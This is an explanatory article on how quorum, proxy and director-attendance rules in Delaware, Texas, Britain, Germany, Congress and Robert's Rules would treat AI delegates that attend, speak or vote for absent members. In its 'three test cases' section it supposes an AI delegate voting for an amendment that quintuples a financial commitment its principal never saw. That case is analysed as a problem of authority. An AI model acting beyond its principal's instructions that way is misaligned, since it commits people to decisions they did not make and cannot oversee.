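# Minimum human participation rules for bodies that include AI delegates

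## What AI delegates are and how meeting rules work

An AI delegate is an AI agent that attends a meeting, speaks or votes on behalf of one particular member, called its principal. Boards, committees and electorates have long had rules about how many members must take part before a decision counts, and the people who wrote those rules mostly assumed that participants would be human. Under a minimum human participation rule, or human minimum, the body can act only if a set number or share of people take part themselves.

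A nine-member committee might meet with three members attending in person, four sending AI agents they have each briefed, and two neither attending nor sending anyone. Its rules, written without AI agents in mind, require a majority of the members to be present before it does any business. If the agents count as present, seven of the nine seats are filled and the meeting can go ahead. If only people count, three members are present, which is too few. Even if the chair counts the agents as present, it is still unclear whether they may vote. If they may, the four agents can outvote the three people.

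### Four roles for AI in a meeting

News stories about AI in the boardroom tend to mix up several different things. The most common is a tool that a member uses. Retail Banker International reported that directors of Lloyds Banking Group in Britain use an AI agent to review confidential papers and prepare for meetings. The director still attends, and the software does not count as present.

An AI can also attend meetings as an observer or adviser, without voting or representing anyone. Sugue (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* that Claude Meetings, which Anthropic launched as a beta in November 2026, joins a video call as a participant, takes questions by voice or chat and normally replies in writing. Some boards have made the role official. Bana and Julka (2026) describe in *The rise of AI board members* how the Abu Dhabi company International Holding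 Company named a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer in early 2024.

An AI member holds its own seat and represents nobody. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) gives the example of SKAI, which is on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. An AI delegate instead uses its principal's seat, and the principal can still take that seat if someone switches the delegate off.

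Delegates of this kind exist mainly in research. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (2024) uses the term *AI delegate* for an agent that can "fully represent the user" in complex affairs and in dealings with other people or agents. The cases reported in the business press are usually messengers, which deliver what someone has already decided and make no choices of their own. In April 2026, Sam Sidhu, the chief executive of Customers Bank, told analysts half an hour into an earnings call that his AI clone had delivered his prepared remarks, according to *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead* (Burleigh, 2026). The marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, used a video of his AI avatar to present at a board meeting he could not attend, according to *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is about the closest a reported boardroom case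 comes to an AI delegate, but it is not very close, because a video cannot take follow-up questions.

The technical step from messenger to delegate is fairly short, though. In the first prototype behind *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), a person triggered pre-recorded replies by hand. In the later version, a language model listened to the meeting and composed the replies. According to the paper, the model often lacks the absent person's intentions, history and knowledge of the organisation, so it can misstate what that person thinks.

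Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026), in *Speak for Me*, measured how well a delegate can stand in for someone. They used 137 recorded meetings in which four people, each with an assigned job, designed a remote control. They gave an AI delegate a profile of one participant and a briefing, both drawn from material before the test segment, then replayed the rest of the meeting turn by turn. At each turn the delegate chose whether to speak and what to say. They judged it against the points the real participant had gone on to make.

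A delegate working from a prompt and the transcript stayed silent on 51.4 percent of the occasions when its principal had something to contribute. Khan and colleagues' own design, which keeps a running record of the topic, the open questions and who has taken which position, cut that to 2.5 percent. It also doubled the share of the principal's points that the delegate made in time, from 26.1 to 52.2 percent, but the delegate still missed nearly half. The test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. Even with a newer model, though, the people in a replayed meeting could not react to the delegate. The researchers tested speaking in someone's place, and bargaining or voting for them may be harder.

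### Quorum, majority and proxy

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a body to act validly. A meeting without a quorum is inquorate and cannot do substantive business. According to Purdue Extension's *Robert's Rules of Order Cheat Sheet*, the purpose of a quorum is to stop an unrepresentative group from acting in the name of the whole organisation.

The Delaware courts heard an extreme case in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*. Farley was the only director left on a three-seat board when he issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The company's bylaws set the quorum at a majority of all the directors, so one director out of three could not validly do either.

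A quorum must also last throughout the meeting's business. American clubs and societies usually follow the manual *Robert's Rules of Order*. Its *Frequently asked questions* say that members may presume a quorum continues until the chair or another member points out that it has gone. Later objections do not normally affect what the meeting has already done, but clear and convincing proof that the quorum was missing can invalidate a decision retroactively. If a committee relies on four AI agents to reach its quorum and has no rule allowing this, its decisions may therefore be found invalid months later.

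"Majority" means more than half, but the total it is measured against varies. Suppose that on another day the nine-seat committee has no AI agents and six members attend. Three vote yes, two vote no and one abstains. The motion has a majority of the votes cast, which is all that Robert's Rules ordinarily require. It lacks a majority of the members present, since three is only half of six. It also lacks a majority of all nine seats, which would take five votes.

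Company law uses more than one of these measures. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can act for the board. California has a similar default. *The case of the insufficient majority* gives the example of a seven-member board, where four directors make a quorum and three of them can carry a decision. But creating a board committee requires a majority of the authorised number of directors, so all four would have to agree.

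The choice of measure matters when someone attends without voting. Where a motion needs a majority of those present, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Under that rule, an AI delegate that counted as present but had no vote would have the effect of a vote against every motion.

A proxy is an authority to vote for someone else, and the one who holds it is the proxyholder. Shareholders often vote by proxy. The part of the Delaware Code that opens with *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* lets a stockholder authorise "another person or persons" to act, and shares represented by proxy count toward the quorum as if their owner were present. The section on directors has no such provision. Robert's Rules allow proxies only if the law or the bylaws call for them, because proxy voting is "incompatible with the essential characteristics of a deliberative assembly". An AI delegate with a vote looks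 much like a proxyholder, but the Delaware wording refers to persons.

How free a body is to change any of this depends on where the rule comes from. Statute comes first. Below it sit the body's own constitutional documents, such as a company's certificate of incorporation and its bylaws, and a manual like Robert's Rules fills whatever gaps remain. One paragraph of Delaware's section 141 shows the range:

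- Every director must be a natural person, that is, a human being and not a company or other legal person. The paragraph allows no exception.
- The quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, but only by default. The certificate or the bylaws may raise it.
- The bylaws may also lower the quorum, unless the certificate forbids it, though never below one third of the directors.

That minimum is lower than people tend to expect. If the nine-member committee described at the start were a Delaware board with the lowest quorum the law permits, one third, the three people who came could have done business without any of the agents. No bylaw can make an AI a director of a Delaware corporation, but a chess club could write AI delegates into its bylaws if the law it operates under does not prohibit it.

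### Deliberating and adding up

Robert's Rules oppose proxies because members of a deliberative body are meant to hear one another, and possibly change their minds, before they decide. According to the summary in City of Pendleton's *Robert's Rules of Order*, members have a fundamental right to discuss every question thoroughly before they act. Even if a chair telephones every board member separately and each one approves a proposal, Robert's Rules do not recognise that as approval by the board, because there was no meeting at which anyone could have argued against it.

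Other votes only add up choices. Referendums work this way, and shareholder votes mostly do too, because shareholders decide separately and nobody expects discussion at the annual meeting to change their minds. The line between the two kinds of vote is not perfectly sharp. Delaware lets a board act without a meeting, and so without discussion, if every director consents in writing or electronically.

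Much of the difficulty with AI delegates comes from the difference between adding up votes and deliberating. When a vote only adds up choices, little is lost if an agent faithfully delivers its principal's decision. In a deliberative body, the principal misses the discussion. If the agent has fixed instructions, the other members cannot change its vote by arguing with it. If it can change its vote in response to what it hears, the principal did not make the final choice. Neither arrangement is obviously unworkable, and people have sent human substitutes under both, but a body that admits AI delegates should know which one it is getting.

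AI delegates can also make a quorum ineffective if they count as present for absent members. ForkLog, writing about online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens but mostly don't vote, cites an old suggestion by the blockchain entrepreneur Trent McConaghy that busy token holders give control to an AI delegate so that "we'd always get quorum". He meant this as a benefit, and it is one for an organisation that can never pass anything. But the quorum would no longer prevent a small group from running the meeting, because the absent members' agents would make up the numbers.

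### How far practice has gone

Boards have quickly adopted AI as a tool but have barely used it in the other roles. Birchall reported that in April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support boardroom work. Lloyds' corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, described it as a trial meant to help people prepare for discussions. Board Intelligence, which sells software and advice to boards, supplies the agent. The firm's chief executive, Pippa Begg, can imagine a later version that interrupts directors to disagree with them, but she called giving AI a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap".

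A widely repeated figure also comes from Board Intelligence, whose survey found that 49 percent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. The sample was 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, all from organisations with revenues above £50 million. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026), the firm's announcement, reports that 84 percent said their boards had discussed which decisions should be led by humans and which by AI, a looser measure than active review.

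A company that sells AI to boards has an interest in both results, and saying yes to either question commits a respondent to very little. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026), published on the World Economic Forum's website in September, repeats the 49 percent figure, and Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence. The survey is decent evidence that the subject is on boards' agendas, but not that they have settled anything.

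Surveys give different impressions of how widely directors use AI. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, asked 531 governance professionals and found that 92 percent of the directors among them used AI for board work, while 63 percent of boards had no formal policy on it. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a Deloitte survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, found that nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled AI for board activities. Most respondents were unsure whether their directors used it. Both surveys could be accurate if directors are using AI on their own initiative without telling the company, which seems likely enough.

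Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this remains "very uncommon". None of these figures includes members who send an agent in their place. Rules written for that case are also hard to find, so most of the relevant statutes and case law concern human stand-ins.

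## What may be delegated, and to whom

The rules for human stand-ins depend mostly on how much the stand-in gets to decide. A member who sends a colleague with a sealed ballot delegates almost nothing, while a member who tells the colleague to do whatever seems best delegates the whole decision. Several arrangements lie in between, and an AI delegate could work under any of them.

### A scale of delegation

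Suppose the nine-member committee is about to vote on renting an office for one year at $40,000, and one member cannot attend. She could send a delegate, human or AI, on any of these terms:

| Arrangement | What the member settles beforehand | What the delegate decides |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Her vote, already written down | Nothing |
| Proxy with fixed instructions | "Vote yes on the office" | Whether the motion is still the one she meant |
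| Proxy with conditional instructions | "Vote yes if the rent is under $45,000 and the treasurer agrees, otherwise no" | Whether the conditions hold |
| Proxy free to decide | Only who will vote for her | How to vote, after hearing the debate |
| Delegate free to bargain and amend | A goal, perhaps with limits | How to vote, what to propose and what to concede |

A messenger delivers a vote that already exists, while a proxyholder with fixed instructions still has to cast one. This difference matters when the meeting does something unexpected, such as when the committee splits a motion in two. The messenger has only one ballot and doesn't know how to apply it. The proxyholder has to work out which half the instruction covers.

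Conditional instructions vary the most in how much they leave to the delegate. Anyone can check the condition in "Vote yes if the rent is under $45,000," but "Vote yes if the terms are reasonable" leaves the delegate almost as free as having no instructions would. A language model will accept either as a prompt, so a member can easily delegate more than she meant to. One way to tell who is making the choice is to imagine two careful clerks who each have the instructions and a full record of the meeting. The member has made the choice if the clerks would always arrive at the same vote, and the delegate is making it if they could reasonably disagree.

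Human proxyholders already work at several points on this scale. Open Casebook explains that shareholders in large American companies mostly vote by marking choices on a proxy card that the board sends out, which gives the proxyholder fixed instructions. Swiss companies can appoint an independent representative to vote for their shareholders. Under the Swiss provisions on Fedlex, that representative must follow the shareholders' instructions and abstain if there are none. The National Law Review describes a general proxy as one that lets the holder do anything the shareholder could have done in person.

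### Why shareholders may use proxies and directors may not

All of those examples concern shareholders, and company law places few limits on their proxies. The Delaware Code limits a stockholder's proxy to three years unless the document provides for longer. The stockholder can revoke it unless it states that it is irrevocable and the proxyholder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company. In Britain, section 324 of the Companies Act, *Rights to appoint proxies* (2024), allows a shareholder's proxyholder to attend and speak at meetings as well as vote.

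An ordinary shareholder votes in her own interest. She can vote selfishly or carelessly, and the other shareholders are not entitled to her opinion. She can also sell her shares to almost anyone. *Vote*, a chapter from an older edition of Robert's Rules, concludes that if she can transfer her shares to a stranger, there is no objection to her letting a stranger vote for her.

Directors, by contrast, manage other people's money. The classic American authority on whether they can send someone else is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co* (1915). Two factions each claimed to run a company that had never started trading. One faction relied on the minutes of a board meeting on October 29, 1913, which listed three directors as present. One of them, Waples, had received no notice of the meeting, did not attend, and signed the minutes afterwards. The minutes also recorded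 that the board had agreed to buy patents from another of the three for $4 million in shares.

The Chancellor held that the meeting was invalid. He wrote that directors had to attend in person so that each could have "not only the vote, but the voice" of the others, or at least of enough of them to make a quorum. Waples could not make up for his absence by approving the decisions later, even if he had since learned every word the others had spoken.

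A director therefore could not vote by proxy. The Chancellor gave the usual reason, that directors are agents of the stockholders and an agent cannot pass on his powers. He thought a deeper reason was that a director's colleagues have a right to "his judgment, experience and business ability".

These reasons have different consequences for a board that wants to admit AI delegates. If the objection is that stockholders chose this director and nobody else, the other directors have no power to waive it. If the duty is owed to the other directors, perhaps they could. The same opinion gives an example of a waiver. Only one of the three founders attended the company's founding meeting, and a Miss Murphey voted for the other two under powers of attorney. The Chancellor let the meeting stand because the founder who attended had not objected. But he distinguished founders from directors, whose attendance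 he called obligatory, so a board would be unwise to rely on everyone's agreement alone.

*Lippman* is a slightly weaker precedent on proxies than its reputation suggests. No director in the case had sent a proxy. The dispute was about missing notice and a late signature, and the remarks on proxies were a step in the argument. On appeal, Heisel (1918), writing for the majority in *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co*, found that no meeting had taken place on October 29, so the court did not need to consider whether Waples could approve one afterwards.

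Lawyers nevertheless treat the rule as settled. According to the guide *Directors Cannot Vote By Proxy at Board Meetings*, an absent Delaware director may not even send a stand-in to cast a vote the director has already chosen. The guide wrongly credits the Chancellor's words to the Delaware Supreme Court, but its conclusion fits his reasoning. If approving a decision with full knowledge of the debate is not enough, choosing a vote before the debate begins should not be enough either.

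### Clubs, societies and committees

Robert's Rules takes much the same approach to ordinary members. In a passage quoted by Hampden-Sydney College, it describes membership of a deliberative assembly as "individual, personal, and nontransferable". A chess club member, for example, cannot sell her membership to a stranger, so the argument about shares does not apply to her.

*Vote* also objects that proxies conflict with the equality of members, because debate is of little use when one person may hold more votes than everybody else combined. This is a fair objection to people collecting proxies, and some bodies cap the number one person can hold. It is weaker against AI delegates if each member has one and each delegate casts one vote.

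The other objection is about privacy. Some societies hold members-only meetings, and the older edition said their proxyholders should be members too. An AI delegate is not a member, and sending one lets an outside system listen to the discussion. Voting alone would not require this access. The same chapter allows voting by mail for elections and bylaw amendments if the society's rules provide for it. Each member receives the printed text and answers yes or no, which works because nobody can change the text while the ballots are in the mail.

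### Where directors can send someone

Unlike Delaware, Texas lets a nonprofit's directors vote by written proxy if the certificate of formation or the bylaws authorise it, under the Texas Business Organizations Code's *Voting in Person or by Proxy* (2003). Ordinary members may vote by proxy unless those documents provide otherwise (*Voting of Members*). A director's proxy does not count towards a quorum (*Quorum*).

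The Texas section on directors does not specify who may hold the proxy, so a Texas nonprofit is one of the more promising places to try a voting AI delegate, though a court might well assume that a proxyholder has to be a person.

In Britain, an alternate director is someone a director appoints to take decisions in his or her absence. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* contain standard provisions for alternates in public companies. A director may appoint a fellow director, or anyone else the board approves by resolution. The alternate must sign a statement of willingness to act. Unless the company's articles specify otherwise, the alternate counts as a director for all purposes, is liable for their own acts and omissions, and is not the appointing director's agent. The appointment ends if the appointing director revokes it, dies or leaves the board. According to Inform Direct's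 *What is an Alternate Director?*, the model articles for private companies have no such provisions, so a private company that wants to allow alternates needs to provide for them in its own articles.

Alternate directors have the same rights in a meeting as the directors they replace, so they have the most discretion of any delegate and can bargain and amend. The rest of the board loses the absent director's judgement but gains the alternate's, and can hold the alternate responsible for it. An AI agent can imitate that judgement to some extent, but it cannot legally agree to serve, and nobody can sue it. A company could change its articles to make the appointing director liable for the agent, but the agent would then be closer to a proxy than to an alternate.

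In German stock companies, by contrast, members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers, may not have deputies or hand their duties to others. An absent member can still take part in a decision by having a messenger deliver a written vote. The messenger is normally another member. An outsider may deliver the vote only if the bylaws let outsiders attend in place of absent members and the absent member has authorised that person in text form.

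Companies can make this easier still. One set of German articles on CapEdge lets absent members vote by telephone, fax, email or video, either during the meeting or afterwards within a period the chair sets, unless a member who is present objects. The member still decides but need not have heard the debate. Of these systems, the German one has the most obvious place for software, because its messenger needs no judgement.

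### Can an AI hold a proxy?

Laws on proxies generally refer to persons. The British section refers to "another person", much as Delaware's does. The European Union's *Directive 2007/36/EC* (2007), which covers listed companies, says more explicitly that the proxyholder may be "any other natural or legal person", and the fuller text published by Better Regulation also requires the holder to have legal capacity. An AI system is neither a human being nor a company, so on the plain wording it cannot be a proxyholder in any of these places.

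The general law of agency, which governs people acting for others, supports the same conclusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a definition of agency as an authority or capacity "in one person" to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that an agent must agree to act under the principal's control. Software runs when someone starts it, without agreeing in this sense.

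*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, but it also cites Fischer's argument that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one. The paper suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the system becomes more autonomous.

A simpler way around the problem is to appoint a person or company as a proxyholder who follows the AI's recommendations. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives that would vote for individual investors, and this arrangement could probably accommodate them. It would satisfy the wording and make someone answerable for the vote. It would not help a Delaware director, who cannot appoint a proxyholder of any kind.

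### The argument that AI is only a means of transmission

People who want AI delegates to vote under existing rules can also argue that the AI holds no proxy because it merely transmits the member's own vote. Delaware stockholders can already appoint proxyholders by electronic message, and the board may let them vote by electronic ballot. The Delaware Code requires such a ballot to come with information showing that the stockholder or proxyholder authorised it. On this view, an AI delegate is a more elaborate version of the email system that carries the ballot, and it no more casts the vote than the email system does.

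The argument that a delegate only transmits the member's vote is correct for a messenger. It also holds for fixed instructions, as long as the meeting votes on the motion the member expected. It holds for conditional instructions if two clerks applying them would cast the same vote, which is true of "yes if the rent is under $45,000" but not of "yes if the terms are reasonable". The argument fails completely once the delegate is free to decide, because no vote exists until the delegate chooses one. A delegate that bargains is even further from transmission, since its proposals can change what all the other members vote on.

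A program can vote consistently on a question its principal never thought about, so getting the same answer from it twice does not show that the answer reflects the principal's view.

A better reply is that the principal adopts in advance whatever the AI decides. Businesses do something similar when software places orders for them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, recognises contracts formed by software even when no person reviewed the deal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says the act offers some guidance for AI agents, but that it is uncertain how agency law will adapt to systems that learn or operate on their own.

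This argument seems reasonable for shareholders. A shareholder could vote by tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why she could not adopt a program's answer, provided that the ballot is legally hers. The argument fails for directors because their colleagues are entitled to their judgement, and a director who adopts in advance a decision that someone else will make is not exercising it.

Better technical records would not change this, because a secure log can prove that a member authorised an agent to vote but not that she decided how to vote. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out a similar limit in access to online platforms, where standards such as OAuth let a user give software limited permissions and withdraw them later but do not answer the legal question.

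### Three test cases

The easiest case is an agent that submits a written vote. An absent committee member reads the motion, decides on yes and tells her AI agent to send the ballot before the meeting starts. If the rules allow electronic or postal votes, the only added concern is checking that the ballot really came from her. On a German supervisory board whose articles accept votes by email, she could have sent the message herself. A Delaware board would have to reject the vote, as would a society that follows Robert's Rules and has no bylaw on absentee voting. Both would reject it because she is absent, even if a person delivered it for her.

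In an ordinary meeting under the older Robert's Rules, a member may change her vote until the chair announces the result. A member who sends in a ballot and does not follow the meeting loses this option in practice, because she will not know when she has a reason to use it.

An agent that votes by a stated policy is harder to classify. Suppose the member's policy is to oppose any contract over $50,000 that has not gone out to three bidders. This policy does not cover the $40,000 office lease. The agent can abstain, as the Swiss representative would, and stay within the member's instructions. If it instead infers what she would probably want, it becomes a proxyholder free to decide, even though she still thinks of it as applying her policy.

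Where the policy does give an answer, a shareholder can easily use a delegate, but a director has more difficulty. In *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 Delaware case, several directors had bound themselves by an agreement on how to vote. If seven of them failed to agree, an arbitrator would decide. According to the *Michigan Law Review*'s note on the case, *Corporations*, the court struck down the agreement because it took away the directors' independent judgement and might let an outsider dictate the board's decisions.

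The analogy is imperfect, because a director's own policy is not a contract and she can drop it whenever she likes. Even a director with firm views on competitive bidding can make an exception if she hears at the meeting that only one supplier makes the part the company needs, whereas an agent held to the policy cannot.

The hardest case is an agent that accepts an amendment its principal never saw. Suppose a member tells her agent to support an office lease. Someone then moves to extend the term from one year to five to lock in the annual rent, which raises the commitment from $40,000 to $200,000. The agent reasons that the member wanted the office, and votes yes to the amendment and then to the amended motion.

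Even if she had proposed the lease herself, her agent could not have accepted the change for everyone else by calling it a "friendly amendment". Under Robert's Rules, a motion belongs to the whole assembly once the chair has stated it. The agent has cast two votes, each on a question she had not considered.

Agency law has a way of handling this for human proxyholders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that authority can extend to acts the principal never specified, if the agent reasonably understands that the principal would consent to them. Moving the start of the lease by a week would probably qualify, but quintupling the commitment probably would not. Even a vote outside that authority might bind the member. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes ostensible authority, which binds a principal if her words or conduct led others to believe that the agent had authority and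 they reasonably relied on it. Telling the chair that "my agent speaks for me today" could be enough.

But those doctrines assume that the agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals who want to avoid being bound usually argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. A member with an AI delegate could argue both, and the first argument would be unusually strong. She could wait to see how the lease turned out before deciding whether to disown a vote that the other members had relied on.

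Even an ordinary shareholder proxy leaves some room for this. In *Gottlieb v. McKee*, a Delaware case from 1954, a shareholder sued directors for taking a business opportunity that belonged to the company. The directors replied that the stockholders had ratified the deal, and that management had voted her own shares in favour by proxy. *Corporations*, another *Michigan Law Review* note, reports that the court let her suit continue because she had no notice of the ratification question when she gave the proxy. The ruling did not void the stockholders' vote.

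A body that admits AI delegates can avoid most of the trouble with amendments by requiring each delegate to have written authority over them, with limits, before the meeting opens. A delegate without that authority would abstain whenever the text changed in substance. The chair should decide which changes are substantive, since the delegate would otherwise be judging the extent of its own authority.

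## Who counts as present

A principal might not count as present even if its delegate has full written authority to vote. Voting and counting toward the quorum are separate rights, and a body can grant either without the other.

### Three ways to take part

A member can attend in the room, take part live from elsewhere, or send a representative. In the room or on a video call, the member hears the discussion directly and can answer it. A member who sends a representative does neither, however good the representative is. Delaware's statute on boards makes the same distinction. A director who joins by conference telephone or similar equipment is present in person, provided that all participants can hear each other, but a director who sends someone else is absent.

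An AI delegate counts as absent by this standard, although the chair may not notice. On a video call, a delegate and a remote member can each appear as a name, a face and a voice. The difference is whether the member is listening, so a body that allows remote attendance needs a way to check this before it counts anyone.

### Counting without voting, and voting without counting

In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the US Supreme Court considered whether members who are present but do not vote count toward a quorum. Graves (2025), a federal appeals judge, describes the case in an opinion on proxies in Congress. The House of Representatives had passed a tariff bill on worsted cloth by 138 votes to 3, with 189 members not voting. A House rule let the Speaker count members who sat in the chamber without voting. He found dozens of them, which brought the number present to 212, enough for a quorum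 at the time. The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that the House's power to act comes from "the mere presence of a majority" and does not depend on what those members do.

*Section 22.213. Quorum* (2023) of the Texas Business Organizations Code describes a nonprofit director who votes by proxy as "present", but she "may not be counted toward a quorum". This is the nearest thing in existing statute to a ready-made rule for AI delegates.

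The quorum under that section is a majority of the directors or any lower number, but at least three, set by the certificate of formation or the bylaws. This ensures that some directors attend, but directors voting by proxy can still outvote them. Suppose a nine-member board has three directors attending, four voting by proxy and two taking no part. By default, five must attend, so the board cannot act even though seven of the nine votes are available. If the bylaws set the quorum at three, the board can act, and the four proxy votes can defeat the votes of the three directors who attend.

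The section also seems to stop a nonprofit from raising the figure. Because the quorum is the lesser of the two numbers, a bylaw requiring seven directors out of nine would leave the legal quorum at five. A Texas board that wanted more people present would probably have to require them through a rule other than its quorum.

The rule differs for ordinary members of the same nonprofits. Under the Texas Business Organizations Code's *Section 22.159. Quorum of Members* (2024), members holding one tenth of the votes, "in person or by proxy", make a quorum unless the nonprofit's own documents provide otherwise. In a society of 500 members with one vote each, a quorum takes 50 votes. On the wording alone, one member holding 49 proxies could make a quorum.

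The code gives no reason for treating the two groups differently, but the split fits their roles, since a large membership mostly votes and a board is supposed to deliberate. It also shows that a legislature can set a rule for each role without deciding in general whether a represented person is "really" there.

Neither section mentions AI, but a Texas director who sent an AI delegate would have great difficulty being counted as present. If a court treated the delegate as a proxy, the subsection would exclude her. If the court decided that a proxyholder must be a person, she would be absent. She could still argue that the software was equipment through which she attended the meeting herself, but that would be hard to maintain if she wasn't following the meeting. The classification matters much more for ordinary members, because a delegate would count toward the quorum only if a court accepted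 it as a valid proxy.

### The US House's pandemic rule

The biggest recent dispute about counting absent people as present concerned Congress. On May 15, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the House adopted Resolution 965, which let a member name another member as proxy by sending a signed letter to the Clerk. The proxy could cast the absent member's vote or record her as present, and members recorded as present by proxy counted toward the quorum.

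These House proxies had almost no discretion, which puts them near the messenger end of the scale. According to Courthouse News' *Fifth Circuit wrestles with constitutionality of congressional proxy voting*, absent members had to state in writing how they wanted to vote on each bill, and send new instructions if a bill changed or an unscheduled vote came up. Requiring new instructions also dealt with the problem of amendments that the principal has never seen.

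On December 23, 2022, the House used the rule to pass a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Wilson (2026), in the appeals court's latest opinion on the case, records that 226 of those 427 members took part by proxy. The other 201 voted in person, and it is a coincidence that this equals the number of no votes. They were less than a majority of the House, which is 218 of all 435 seats, or 216 if the four vacant seats are excluded.

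Representative Chip Roy of Texas noticed this during the vote and asked how a quorum could be present. The presiding officer told him that under House rules, members who voted or recorded their presence by proxy counted toward it. Nobody disputes that the House would have lacked a quorum without those members.

Texas sued over two parts of the bill: the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnant employees, and $20 million for a Homeland Security pilot program. The trial court found that the state was entitled to challenge only the first. The case has had three names because the Attorney General, whom the state was suing, kept changing:

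- In *Texas v. Garland*, in February 2024, a federal district court held that a majority of members had to be physically present. It blocked the federal government from enforcing the Act against Texas.
- In *Texas v. Bondi*, in August 2025, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision by 2 to 1.
- In January 2026 the full Fifth Circuit set the panel's decision aside and agreed to hear the case itself, as Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reported.
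- On November 20, 2026, in what was by then *Texas v. Blanche*, the full court ruled for Texas by 9 to 8.

The ruling has little practical effect on Congress for now. *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the House dropped proxy voting when Republicans took control after the 2022 elections. The court also stopped federal agencies only from enforcing the pregnancy provision against Texas, and left the rest of the spending in place. Graves, now in dissent, objected that the majority had not explained why a defect in the whole law should undo only one small part of it.

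The dispute may reach the Supreme Court. In *Fifth Circuit Court Ruling Puts the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act at Risk* (2026), the advocacy group WorkLife Law called on the administration to appeal there. When the full Fifth Circuit heard the case in May, one judge predicted that it would go to the Supreme Court if the block on enforcement stood (Gurrieri, *5th Circ. Judge Hints PWFA Fight May Be Headed For Justices*, 2026).

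### The arguments on each side

The Constitution's Quorum Clause makes a majority of each house a quorum to do business and allows a smaller number to "compel the Attendance of absent Members". It does not use the words "present" or "physical".

Judge Cory Wilson wrote for the full court, having dissented from the panel's decision the year before. His best argument, made in that dissent, is that the framers knew about proxies and never used them to make up a quorum. Britain's House of Lords allowed proxies, but the House of Commons did not, on the theory that its members were already proxies for the people who elected them. Benjamin Franklin's draft Articles of Confederation would have let members of Congress vote by proxy, but required half of them for a quorum "exclusive of Proxies". Alexander Hamilton also suggested proxy voting, but did not suggest that proxies count toward a quorum.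 Texas nonprofits still follow Franklin's approach, allowing votes by proxy but not counting proxies toward a quorum.

In 1789, members of the first Congress waited nearly a month for enough colleagues to arrive, and those already there wrote to absent ones asking them to come. Wilson found no hint that a senator could have named a proxy by letter instead. At the full court's hearing, the judges pointed out that Congress had not used proxies during the War of 1812 or the Spanish flu either. Sean Janda, the government's lawyer, blamed the technology of the time, and Judge Edith Jones answered that telegraphs and telephones existed by the time of the flu.

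Graves, writing for the panel, found nothing in the clause's text that requires physical presence. His most persuasive argument was about the clause's purpose, which both sides agreed was to stop a minority from acting in the name of the whole House. In December 2022 more than 99 percent of members took part in the vote, and most of them voted yes. Graves argued that striking down the law because too many of them were physically absent would hand the losing minority a victory years later. Four members of Congress told the court that some absent colleagues had used their proxies to change their votes as events unfolded.

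He also relied on Congress's everyday practice. Since 1789 the Senate has passed business by unanimous consent, often with only the presiding officer in the room. It has confirmed 69 Supreme Court justices this way. Wilson replied that unanimous consent rests on a presumption that a quorum is still present. A house must gather a real quorum at the start of a session before it may presume this, and any member can end the presumption by pointing out that the quorum has gone. Wilson's legal answer is good, although he accepts that Congress probably does a lot of business with hardly anyone there.

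The judges also disagreed about *Ballin*, in which the Supreme Court said that a house may use any method "reasonably certain to ascertain the fact" that a majority is present. Graves took this to cover a rule that counts proxies. Wilson answered that the House may choose how to count the people who are present, but may not redefine presence to include people who are absent. He seems right, because a roll call, a headcount and a login record are all ways of finding out who came, and marking an absent member as present is not.

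Graves also argued that the founders could not have pictured remote voting but were writing for circumstances they could not foresee, so the purpose of the clause should decide how it applies. Wilson did not need to dispute this, because proxies were nothing new. The same reasoning applies to AI delegates, since they are a new kind of substitute but sending a substitute is an old practice. Video is different because it gives members a new way to attend themselves.

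### What the House case implies for AI delegates

*Texas v. Blanche* interprets one clause of the US Constitution and does not govern boards, clubs or standards committees. Janda reminded the court that company shareholders satisfy their quorum rules without gathering in one room, and that the judges do not assemble to vote on an opinion. Wilson's case is strongest on eighteenth-century practice, which a private body free to write its own rules has no particular reason to follow.

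By analogy, though, the ruling weakens the case for counting AI delegates toward a quorum. The House proxies were elected members of the same body, and each had written instructions for every vote. If they could not make their absent colleagues present, the case is weaker still for software that is not a member of any body and chooses its own votes.

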